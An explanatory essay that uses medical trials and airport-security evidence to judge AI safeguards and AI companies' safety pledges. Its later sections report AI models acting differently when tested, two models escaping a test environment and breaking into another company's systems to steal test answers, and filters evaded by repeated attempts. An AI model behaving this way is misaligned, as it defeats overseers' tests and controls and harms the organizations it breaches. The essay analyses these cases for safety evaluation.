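After ten years, the real-surgery group also scored 9.4 and 5.1 points worse on two 100-point scales of symptoms and function, and 0.86 points worse on a 10-point pain scale. These differences are smaller than the ones the researchers designed the trial to detect (15.5, 11.5 and 2 points). The journal's abstract, reproduced in Medical Brief's *Common knee surgery ineffective, may make things worse*, summarizes the results as "no benefit and possible harm".

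The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that the operation doesn't help. The difference in arthritis was not statistically significant, and the difference in later operations was about eight people against three, which could be due to chance. *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy versus exercise therapy for degenerative meniscal tears* (Berg, Roos and colleagues, 2024) followed a separate trial in which 140 people had either the operation or 12 weeks of exercise therapy. It found no difference in how far arthritis had progressed after ten years.

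Developers could use a similar method to test some AI safeguards. A company might tell two groups of users about a new filter but switch it on for only one. If misuse fell equally in both groups, the announcement would have caused the fall. The fall would still be a benefit, though it might disappear once users discovered that the filter did nothing.

### The surgeons' objections

Britain's professional association of knee surgeons, BASK (2026), welcomed the ten-year results and agreed that surgeons should not offer this operation as the first treatment for a worn meniscus. But it warned that news coverage might lead patients who need surgery to delay or refuse it.

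BASK's first objection is that FIDELITY excluded people whose tears came from an obvious injury, who are often younger. This is correct, but other researchers have studied such patients. Thorlund, Grønne and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing participants from a randomized trial and screened non‐participants*, describe two trials that compared early surgery with exercise therapy in young adults. Neither found a significant difference after one or two years. *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy versus physical therapy for traumatic meniscal tears* reports that both groups in one of these trials averaged 78 out of 100 on a knee score after two years. However, 41% of its exercise group had surgery during that time, as did 30% of the exercise group in the other trial. The results support trying exercise first, but they do not show that young patients can avoid surgery altogether.

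BASK also argues that the operation may help people who have a loose flap of meniscus and a catching sensation that physiotherapy has not relieved. FIDELITY offers some evidence against this. Nearly half of its participants had catching or locking when they joined, and five years later these symptoms were more common after the real operation than after the sham. But the trial excluded people whose knees had recently locked, and Sihvonen and colleagues agree that surgery is right for a knee that is truly stuck.

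BASK is right that FIDELITY provides no evidence about meniscal repair, in which the surgeon sews the torn tissue together instead of removing it. In one of the trials with young adults, surgeons could choose either procedure, but the main comparison combined the two.

Finally, BASK notes that 67% to 80% of FIDELITY's participants had damaged cartilage, so their pain may not have come from the tear. Sihvonen and colleagues reply that they selected patients as surgeons normally do, using symptoms, physical tests and scans. If surgeons cannot tell which knees hurt because of a tear, that helps explain why the operation fails and is not a good reason to keep performing it.

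### Monitoring a cancer instead of treating it at once

Waiting is more serious when the disease can kill. In the British ProtecT trial, Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) compared monitoring, surgery and radiotherapy for prostate cancer that had not spread. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men had a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level can rise when a man has prostate cancer. Of the 2,664 men with localized cancer, 1,643 agreed to be assigned at random to one of the three options. The table gives the results after a median of 15 years.

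| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in group | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy by the end | 61% | 90% | 92% |

The differences in deaths from prostate cancer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). About 22% of all the men died of any cause, with similar numbers in each group. But so few men died of prostate cancer that the trial cannot rule out a worthwhile benefit from immediate treatment. The results are compatible with surgery doing anything from reducing the rate of prostate cancer deaths by 69% to raising it by 39%, compared with monitoring. Taken at face value, they suggest one fewer death from prostate cancer for every 105 men assigned to surgery. Patients have to weigh that possible benefit against the effects of treatment on urinary, bowel and sexual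 function.

The monitored men in ProtecT had PSA tests every three months in the first year and every six to 12 months after that. If a man's PSA level rose by at least 50% within a year, or if he or his doctor was worried, doctors reviewed the case and could offer treatment. By the end of follow-up, 24% of the monitored men were alive and had received no treatment for the cancer. The trial compared immediate treatment with keeping the option of treatment open, so it does not show what would have happened if doctors had ignored the cancers.

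Immediate treatment halved the chance that the cancer would spread. Anyone who used spread as a proxy for death would have expected far fewer deaths. Hamdy and colleagues had expected the extra spread they saw after ten years to affect deaths by year 15. It did not, perhaps partly because newer drugs kept men with advanced cancer alive longer. Spread still matters to patients because it often leads to further treatment, and a difference in deaths could appear later.

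### Thyroid screening in South Korea

In 1999, South Korea started a national cancer screening program. It did not cover the thyroid, but many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound for an extra $30 to $50, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) found that the age-adjusted rate of new thyroid cancers rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012. Surgeons operated on 9,783 of the patients diagnosed from 1999 to 2001 and on 116,556 of those diagnosed from 2011 to 2013.

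These figures from *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies* (Jung, Park and Kang, 2025) show that deaths changed very little.

| Year | New cases | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 12,833 | 330 | 1.28 |
| 2012 | 44,798 | 376 | 1.06 |
| 2015 | 25,576 | 341 | 0.85 |
| 2018 | 29,070 | 372 | 0.80 |

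The adjusted death rate fell by about 17% in the seven years to 2012, while detections soared, and by about 25% in the next six years, after detections had dropped sharply. If early detection had been saving many lives, the death rate should have fallen more slowly in the second period, although some effects of detecting fewer cancers could take longer to appear.

Many thyroid surgery patients in Korea probably had tumors that would never have troubled them. Among more than 15,000 Koreans who had the surgery, it left 11% with a hormone deficiency that disturbs the body's calcium balance and 2% with paralyzed vocal cords.

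South Korea did not assign people to screening at random, so something else could have kept deaths steady while the disease became more common. Kang, Kim and colleagues found evidence against this in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (2020). In 2012, doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer in 148 of every 100,000 people in the richest fifth and 85 of every 100,000 in the poorest fifth, yet the poorest fifth had the highest death rate. Richer people had more scans, which would explain why they had more diagnoses without more deaths.

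Some researchers also worry that doctors have since become too cautious. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that the death rate was more than three times as high among thyroid cancer patients diagnosed in 2018 as among those diagnosed in 2013. They suggested that doctors might be overlooking dangerous cases. Jung and colleagues replied that the mix of patients had changed. Suppose doctors diagnose 40,000 people, of whom 400 (1%) will die of the cancer. If doctors stop looking for 20,000 harmless tumors, the same 400 deaths will make up 2% of cases, so the death rate among patients will double even though no more people die. An AI company that stopped recording trivial incidents would see the share of serious ones rise for the same reason.

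### A screening program that lowered deaths

Early detection can save lives. The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer assigned about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69 either to be invited for regular PSA tests or to receive no invitation. After nine years, the screened group had about 20% fewer deaths from prostate cancer, according to *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*. The drawback was that many more men were diagnosed, 8.2% of the screened group compared with 4.8% of the others.

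At that point, doctors had to screen 1,410 men and treat 48 to prevent one death, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports. By 23 years, the benefit had grown to one death prevented for every 456 men screened, according to *The performance of prostate‐specific antigen density in long‐term prostate cancer‐mortality risk prediction*. An evaluator who stopped after a few years would have greatly underestimated the program's benefit.

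The results also depended on how doctors carried out the screening and how many men took part. *Comparison of the Swedish and Finnish Centers in the European Randomized Study* reports reductions in deaths ranging from 1% at one center to 37% at another. An American trial found no benefit, but *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer* reports that up to 90% of the men in its comparison group had also had a PSA test. The trial therefore could not show what would have happened without screening.

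The European result is compatible with ProtecT because looking for a disease and treating it immediately are separate decisions. The European trial tested whether men benefited from screening and treatment of some of the cancers it found, while ProtecT tested whether men with localized cancer benefited from immediate treatment. A government can likewise require companies to test AI models without deciding in advance to restrict every model that shows a warning sign.

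### What made waiting safe

The men monitored in ProtecT had a disease that usually progressed slowly. Doctors kept checking it, and treatment could still help later. Hamdy and colleagues contrast their results with those of a Scandinavian trial whose patients had symptoms, about half of them with cancer outside the prostate. In that trial, men who received early treatment did better than those who waited without active monitoring.

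Few AI risks clearly meet all of these conditions. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop over months, which gives researchers time to notice it. A cyberattack by an AI agent could do most of its damage before any official hears of it. Nobody knows how quickly people might lose control of a more capable system, so it would be unwise to assume the process would be slow.

When a danger develops slowly, repeated checks can make up for imperfect monitoring. In ProtecT, about 77% of the men seemed to have low-risk cancer at first, but newer methods classify up to 34% as intermediate or high risk. Doctors had many chances to correct such mistakes, since the schedule called for roughly 18 to 32 PSA tests over 15 years. If each check has a 50% chance of detecting a danger, six independent checks will all miss it only 1.6% of the time.

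Repeated checks on an AI model may not be independent. If the model recognizes safety tests and behaves better during them, as Claude Fable 5.2 seems to, a hundred similar tests may all miss the same problem. By contrast, both banks and victims can report fraud, so a scam that one person misses may still come to light, although many victims never report it.

How a company releases its model partly determines whether a later response would work. If criminals use a model that runs on the company's servers, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model, which protects future victims but does not compensate past ones. It cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. If users become dependent on a chatbot, the company can change it, but a sudden change may distress the most attached users. If humans lose control of AI, they might be unable to apply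 any remedy.

When these conditions are not met, the case for acting early is stronger, provided an effective measure exists. Trimming a worn meniscus would not become useful just because waiting was dangerous for the patient.

### Why overtreatment does not prove action bias

Doctors in South Korea operated on many people who probably did not need surgery, but they may have had reasons other than a preference for acting. Gilbert Welch, a physician who co-wrote an analysis of the Korean figures, told The ASCO Post that doctors and hospitals earned a fee for each service. Thyroid scans were easy to sell, and the lumps they revealed led to profitable biopsies. A clinic that overtreats for money may be acting rationally in its own interest.

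Fear of lawsuits could have the same effect. A doctor may expect a patient to sue over a missed cancer but not over an unnecessary operation that went smoothly. Treating the patient then carries less legal risk, even when waiting would be better for them.

Doctors can also be honestly mistaken. Knee surgeons had a plausible theory, since a scan showed a tear and the patient had pain in the same place. Most of their patients then improved after surgery. Without a sham group, even a surgeon with no preference for operating could have concluded that the operation worked.

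South Korea's experience suggests that beliefs mattered as well as money. New thyroid cancer cases fell by 43% between 2012 and 2015. The Korean Thyroid Association had advised doctors in 2010 to perform fewer biopsies, and in 2014 some doctors publicly criticized thyroid screening. Neither step directly changed what a clinic could charge for a scan. But the fall began before the public criticism, so the criticism can explain only the later part.

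ProtecT comes closer to showing action bias. About 30% of the monitored men had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, often without evidence that their cancer had progressed. Hamdy and colleagues think the reason was probably anxiety among patients or their doctors. But they did not measure it, and a patient might reasonably accept some side effects to stop worrying.

An AI company might also commission an unnecessary audit for reasons other than action bias. The auditor might profit from recommending it, the company's lawyers might want something to show a court, or incidents might have fallen by chance after the last audit. To find action bias, researchers would have to remove these other reasons and see whether people still chose the worse option. The antibiotic experiments by Thorpe and colleagues did roughly that, because nobody stood to earn money or face a lawsuit, and some participants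 had learned that the drug would not work.

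## Airport security: covert tests and cost estimates

Evidence on whether airport security works is less direct than these trials, because nobody can assign terrorists to airports at random. It comes from undercover testers, who try to carry weapons past screeners, and from analysts, who estimate how common attacks would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Most of this evidence concerns the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress set up two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

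### Schneier's critique and his defense

In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier says he coined the term "security theater" to describe the TSA. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it as security designed mainly to make people feel more secure, while *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines it as security that makes people feel safer without improving their safety. Because the first definition concerns purpose and the second concerns effect, they require different evidence.

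One of Schneier's examples of security theater is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after September 11 with no bullets in their guns. In 2007, TSA chief Kip Hawley used the term for his agency's confiscation of cigarette lighters, according to *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007). He ended the practice because terrorists could set off a bomb just as easily with small batteries.

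Schneier thinks frightened people want their leaders to do something, and leaders often respond with a measure aimed at the details of the last attack. Such a measure helps only if the next attackers use the same method. He argues that intelligence, investigation and emergency response work better but are largely invisible, so they don't help politicians win elections. British police, for example, used ordinary detective work to catch a group that planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and would have caught them whatever target or weapon the plotters chose.

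Yet Schneier also defended some security theater, because fear is a harm too. He described a hospital that put electronic tags on newborn babies to prevent abductions. Only about 233 infants had been abducted this way in the United States over 22 years, or one in every 375,000 births. The tags did little for safety, but they were a cheap way to help parents relax when staff took a baby away for tests. Schneier thought the troops with empty guns were probably justified for the same reason. His defense applies only when people feel less safe than they are. By 2009, he preferred that leaders calm the public directly, by acting unafraid.

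*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* lists 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003 that resulted from fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening, presumably because people drove instead. Visible guards may prevent some road deaths by persuading nervous travelers to fly, but long lines and pat-downs may cause others by leading people to drive. The estimate does not separate deaths due to fear from deaths due to inconvenience, so it cannot show whether visible security prevented more road deaths than it caused.

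### What the undercover testers found

In 2015, testers from the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, posed as passengers and got test items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. If the 70 attempts were typical, screeners would detect between 1% and 12% of such items. But testers choose items and hiding places to find weaknesses, so their attempts may not resemble those of real attackers.

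That September, the DHS inspector general, John Roth, completed a report on covert tests at eight of the roughly 440 airports where TSA screened passengers. Roth (2015) told Congress that the results were secret. He did call them "disappointing and troubling" and blamed technology, human error and TSA's procedures, The Washington Times (2015) reported. The testers had no special knowledge or training, according to Techdirt's *TSA*, so skilled attackers might have done even better.

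TSA already knew about the problem because its internal tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Defense Daily also reported that screeners at Minneapolis-St. Paul failed nine of 12 tests and passed two, with one inconclusive.

The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. Its public summary (DHS OIG, 2017) describes weaknesses in the screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, but gives no failure rate or number of tests. RT's *‘Disturbing’: TSA fails around 80% of undercover tests* (2017) put the failure rate at about 80%. This figure is weak evidence, and without the number and type of tests, it does not establish that screeners had improved since 2015.

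Covert tests reduce risk only if somebody fixes the weaknesses they reveal. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that TSA did not track whether airport staff carried out national recommendations based on its covert tests. Nine weaknesses that such tests had uncovered were still formally unresolved in September 2018. TSA had set no deadlines for resolving them, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*.

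The GAO also reviewed a program in which TSA officers watched passengers for suspicious behavior. By 2013, TSA had spent about $900 million on it. The GAO cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behavior no better than chance or only slightly better. It recommended that TSA limit the program's funding. In 2017, it found that TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 behavioral signs on its revised list. The GAO's findings undermined the main reason to expect the officers to catch attackers, although it did not measure how many they would catch.

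### The end of the shoe rule

TSA began requiring passengers in standard lines to take off their shoes in August 2006, almost five years after Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami, according to CBS News. Schneier counts the rule among those that made nobody safer. DHS ended it on July 8, 2025. The department said the change would shorten waits and make travel more pleasant, and that newer technology and other layers of security would keep passengers safe (WTOP, *TSA's “shoes-on” policy faces pushback from prominent Senate Democrat*, 2026).

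Within weeks, the inspector general warned DHS that many of TSA's body scanners could not effectively detect threats in shoes, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. The inspector general based the warning on a new round of covert tests and issued the final report in November 2025. The results are secret, so the public has no recent failure rate for TSA checkpoints.

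DHS allowed only 13 people to see one key finding, and none of them was in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Kristi Noem, then DHS secretary, told Congress that the department had carried out all the report's recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general replied that his office had received no evidence of this. The following month, a senator demanded that TSA bring the rule back.

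If the scanners do miss threats in shoes, the old rule gave some protection against bombs like Reid's, because it sent shoes through an X-ray machine. That would show that a rule aimed at the last attack can still do some good, but not that this rule was worth its cost, since an attacker could have hidden explosives elsewhere. Officials may also drop a measure because the public dislikes it. Ending the shoe rule was popular, but that does not establish that DHS ended it for that reason.

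### How many attacks justify a measure

A failure rate does not show whether screening is worth its cost. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller therefore use a break-even method. It avoids the need to predict how often terrorists will attack, by calculating the attack rate at which a measure pays for itself:

Break-even attack rate = annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of that loss prevented)

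Suppose a program costs $1 billion a year, an attack would do $5 billion of damage, and the program prevents 10% of that loss on average. It then saves $500 million per attack and breaks even at two attacks a year. If it prevented 20%, it would break even at one. Officials only need to judge whether the true attack rate is likely to be above or below the break-even rate.

In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), Stewart and Mueller compared the cost per life saved of two protections against hijacking: hardened cockpit doors, which airlines had to install by 2003, and air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers. They assumed that, without the new security measures, an attack like September 11 would happen once a decade and kill an average of 300 people a year.

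| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Reduction in risk | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

US regulators typically accepted costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the doors were good value and the marshals were far too expensive. Stewart and Mueller had no data on how well either measure stops hijackers. They assumed that a marshal on board would be as effective as a hardened door, but that marshals were on only 10% of flights. Under these assumptions, the doors prevented ten times as many deaths for less than a twentieth of the cost. Even if marshals stopped every hijacking on the flights they covered and no other security measure worked, they would cost $30 million per life saved.

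*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) presents a more detailed model, in which hijackers must get past a series of independent layers of security. Stewart and Mueller assumed that each of 11 layers before boarding, such as intelligence and checkpoint screening, has a 10% chance of stopping a plot. Together with passengers, crew and hardened doors, these layers stop about 93% of plots, so any further measure can act only on the remaining 7%. The table shows how often attacks would have to occur for each of three further measures to break even, if each attack did $50 billion of damage.

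| Measure | Annual cost | Further reduction in risk | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 attacks a year |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | One attack every 45 years |
| Second barrier, used when the cockpit door is open | $13.5 million | 5% | One attack every 200 years |

Under the same model, hardened doors, which cost $40 million a year, would break even at about one attack every 250 years. This comparison fits poorly with Schneier's idea that effective security is mostly invisible, since any passenger can see a cockpit door, while marshals try to blend in.

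The 2.4 attacks would succeed if there were no security at all, but the other layers would stop most of them. Marshals would be worth their cost if, without them, hijackers would get past the other layers about once every four years. That is still far more often than anything the United States has experienced, but it sounds less absurd than two successful attacks a year.

The detection rates are guesses, and the covert tests suggest that some experts guessed too high. Stewart and Mueller cite a former TSA employee who estimated that screeners would detect 75% to 85% of weapons and that officers watching for suspicious behavior would detect 60% of terrorists. Screeners caught the 2015 testers about 4% of the time, which is closer to the 10% assumed in the model than to the former employee's estimate. Weaker screening makes marshals more useful, since more hijackers get on board, but not enough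 to justify their cost. Even if the layers before boarding stopped no one, marshals would break even only at about 1.1 attacks a year.

Stewart and Mueller proposed adding second cockpit barriers, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the air marshals' budget by 75%. In their model, keeping all the marshals as well would cost another $900 million a year and reduce risk by only a further 0.1 percentage points. By that estimate, a government could cut the marshals' budget with almost no loss of safety and spend the money elsewhere.

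### Deterrence, changed targets and rare attacks

Defenders of screening reply that its main benefit is deterring attackers, which covert tests don't measure because testers aren't deterred. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, told Rahmanan that hijackings of US airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government made screening universal. Screening was not the only reason for the fall, but Price argues that even the primitive checkpoints of the time deterred attackers.

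A plot may also need several people to get through. If screeners catch each person 4% of the time, there is about a 15% chance that they will catch at least one of four armed hijackers, and one arrest could expose the others. Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, so officials have a good reason to keep failure rates secret, but that does not explain why DHS kept a finding from the leaders of the agency that had to fix the problem.

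Stewart and Mueller's method can include deterrence, since they define risk reduction to cover attacks that a measure deters as well as those it stops. However, deterrence is hard to measure. Suppose that without marshals hijackers would succeed once a decade, and each attack would cost $50 billion. Marshals would then have to prevent 24% of those attacks to break even, although they are on perhaps one flight in ten. They could do so if hijackers greatly fear meeting one, but nobody has shown that they do.

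Deterred attackers may choose another target, which reduces the benefit. In the $1 billion example, if half of the prevented damage happened elsewhere instead, the program would prevent only 5% of the loss and would need four attacks a year to break even. Schneier gives the example of defending railways and having terrorists bomb a shopping mall instead. But he accepts that aircraft are especially attractive targets, because a small bomb can kill everyone on board, so moving an attack to a less vulnerable place can still save lives. Stewart and Mueller add that many terrorists are poor planners who adapt less than people expect.

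The record of attacks cannot establish whether TSA's measures work. Other measures may explain the 25 years without another September 11, and the knife that TSA found hidden in a tube of toothpaste may have belonged to someone with no plan to attack. Suppose hijackers would succeed once a decade without air marshals, and marshals prevented a tenth of those attacks. The chance of 25 years without a successful attack would then be about 8% without marshals and 11% with them. For the same reason, critics cannot conclude much from the 59 arrests marshals had made by 2008, none of them related to terrorism.

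### Which lessons apply to AI safeguards

An AI company's count of blocked harmful requests has the same limits as TSA's count of confiscated knives. It doesn't measure how many requests got through or how many of the blocked ones would have led to harm. Outsiders can learn more from unannounced tests with a known number of attempts, followed by evidence that the company fixed what the testers found. Schneier's warning about designing defenses around the last attack also applies. A filter that blocks only the wording of a recent attack resembles the ban on lighters, because an attacker can rephrase the request.

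Stewart and Mueller assume in their model that layers of security fail independently. Layers of AI safeguards may not fail independently, just as repeated tests of one AI system may all miss the same problem. If three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, one harmful request in 1,000 will get past all three if their failures are independent, but up to one in ten will if the filters tend to miss the same requests.

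Deterrence makes up for a low detection rate less well in AI safeguards than in airport screening. A terrorist caught once at a checkpoint may go to prison, but someone who misuses a chatbot can often try again with little risk. If a filter stops 90% of attempts, a person who makes 22 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of getting through at least once. Companies can make repeated attempts riskier by closing accounts or reporting crimes to the police, but this does not help with open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Deterrence also cannot prevent a malfunction caused by a flaw in training. For these dangers, a low detection rate in a realistic test is stronger evidence against a safeguard than it would be for an airport checkpoint.

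The argument that rare attacks provide little evidence about whether a safeguard works applies to catastrophes but not to common harms such as fraud, because investigators could compare fraud losses with and without the safeguard. AI developers can also test a model with thousands of automated attacks (red-teaming), while the best-known result on airport screening comes from 70 covert tests.

Schneier's defense of reassurance is hard to extend to the most severe AI risks. He could justify the hospital's tags because he knew abductions were rare enough that parents' fear exceeded the danger. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to make that comparison, so a company that calms the public may be correcting an exaggerated fear or hiding a real danger.

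## Records of AI companies' safety work and safety funders' grants

Outsiders who judge AI companies and safety funders rely mostly on what those organizations publish, such as policies, test reports, lists of software flaws and numbers of people trained. They rarely have a count of failures like the one undercover testers can keep at airports. Most of the published records describe outputs, though a few show that somebody changed what they were doing.

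### Grading companies on what outsiders can see

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the institute's summary of the results for five of the companies. "Existential safety" covers preparation for AI that could escape human control.

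| Area | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
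| Overall | 37 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

The index partly measures visible activity. The three highest-ranked companies each received their best grade for information sharing, the area with the most indicators. A company would earn little credit for unannounced work, such as filtering training data.

The institute sent the companies a survey to fill such gaps. Five of the nine completed it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The four that did not respond (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four places. If answering the survey had nothing to do with a company's rank, the chance of the four landing there would be 1 in 126. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, or not answering may itself have lowered their grades.

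Disclosure still has some value, because outsiders cannot check a policy they have not seen. The reviewers also assessed the documents' contents and criticized safety frameworks that lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Their grades are therefore informed opinions about company practices, but nobody has converted them into estimates of harm prevented.

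Other reviewers might have graded differently. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalizes companies that publish open-weight models and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

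Researchers could test the index by checking whether companies with better grades later have fewer serious incidents. The first case doesn't fit that pattern, since OpenAI led the risk assessment category and in July 2026 two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. But one incident is weak evidence, and OpenAI discovered and disclosed it. A company with no monitoring might have had a worse incident and not reported it.

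### OpenAI's disputed safeguard

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as the first of its models to reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. As a result, OpenAI screened conversations for dangerous hacking requests and required people who often used the riskiest functions to verify their identity.

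The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out another required safeguard, one meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

The dispute is about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column lists the safeguards required at each level. For High cybersecurity capability, it requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company, and sets no further condition. The column beside it describes the danger and mentions models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out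 a long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from before the dispute, had said that the table "probably" meant what the Midas Project took it to mean.

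The critics have the better reading of the safeguards column, though OpenAI's reading explains why the other column mentions autonomy. OpenAI's position has another weakness regardless of the wording. The company admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, yet it left out safeguards for autonomy because those imperfect tests had not shown a dangerous ability. For cybersecurity, it applied safeguards because it couldn't rule one out.

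OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model after the fact. It acknowledges in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way the disputed safeguard would require, but it thought the monitoring gave some evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave.

This suggests that a published pledge can leave a company free to decide, on the day of a release, what the pledge requires, though it doesn't establish that the release caused harm. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the Midas Project's side, gives other examples. xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing this version of its policy, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%,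 which could reflect either a real improvement or training aimed at the test.

### After the break-in

In the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reports that Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. Several experts also thought the models might have reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer that question at the time and said it was reviewing the incident.

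In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These measures are much stronger evidence of changed behavior than a new policy document would be, because they delayed research and used resources that the company could have put into its products.

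OpenAI also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools, so better safeguards would plausibly have stopped the break-in. But the disputed requirement concerned a different model and large-scale use inside the company, so OpenAI might have met it in February and still left the July test unmonitored.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

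Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the unconditional promise.

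Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to delay highly capable models only in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their level of safety. If a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, neither commitment applies. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but it has not promised to do so outside the circumstances above.

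Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company acting alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for more powerful models.

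These reasons rest on an argument about what would happen if Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on. According to the policy, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Suppose Anthropic's models contribute 2 units of expected harm a year. If it pauses and four competitors each add 0.3 units by taking its customers and staff, the pause reduces risk by 0.8 units. If each adds 0.6 units, the pause increases risk by 0.4 units. Nobody has measured the real figures, and Anthropic benefits commercially from the conclusion that it should not stop. The policy states that this situation had not yet arisen.

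Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. Within months of the policy's first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. Both are changes in behavior, and the filters could reduce harm. However, the claim that the policy led to the filters comes from Anthropic itself, which might have built similar ones anyway.

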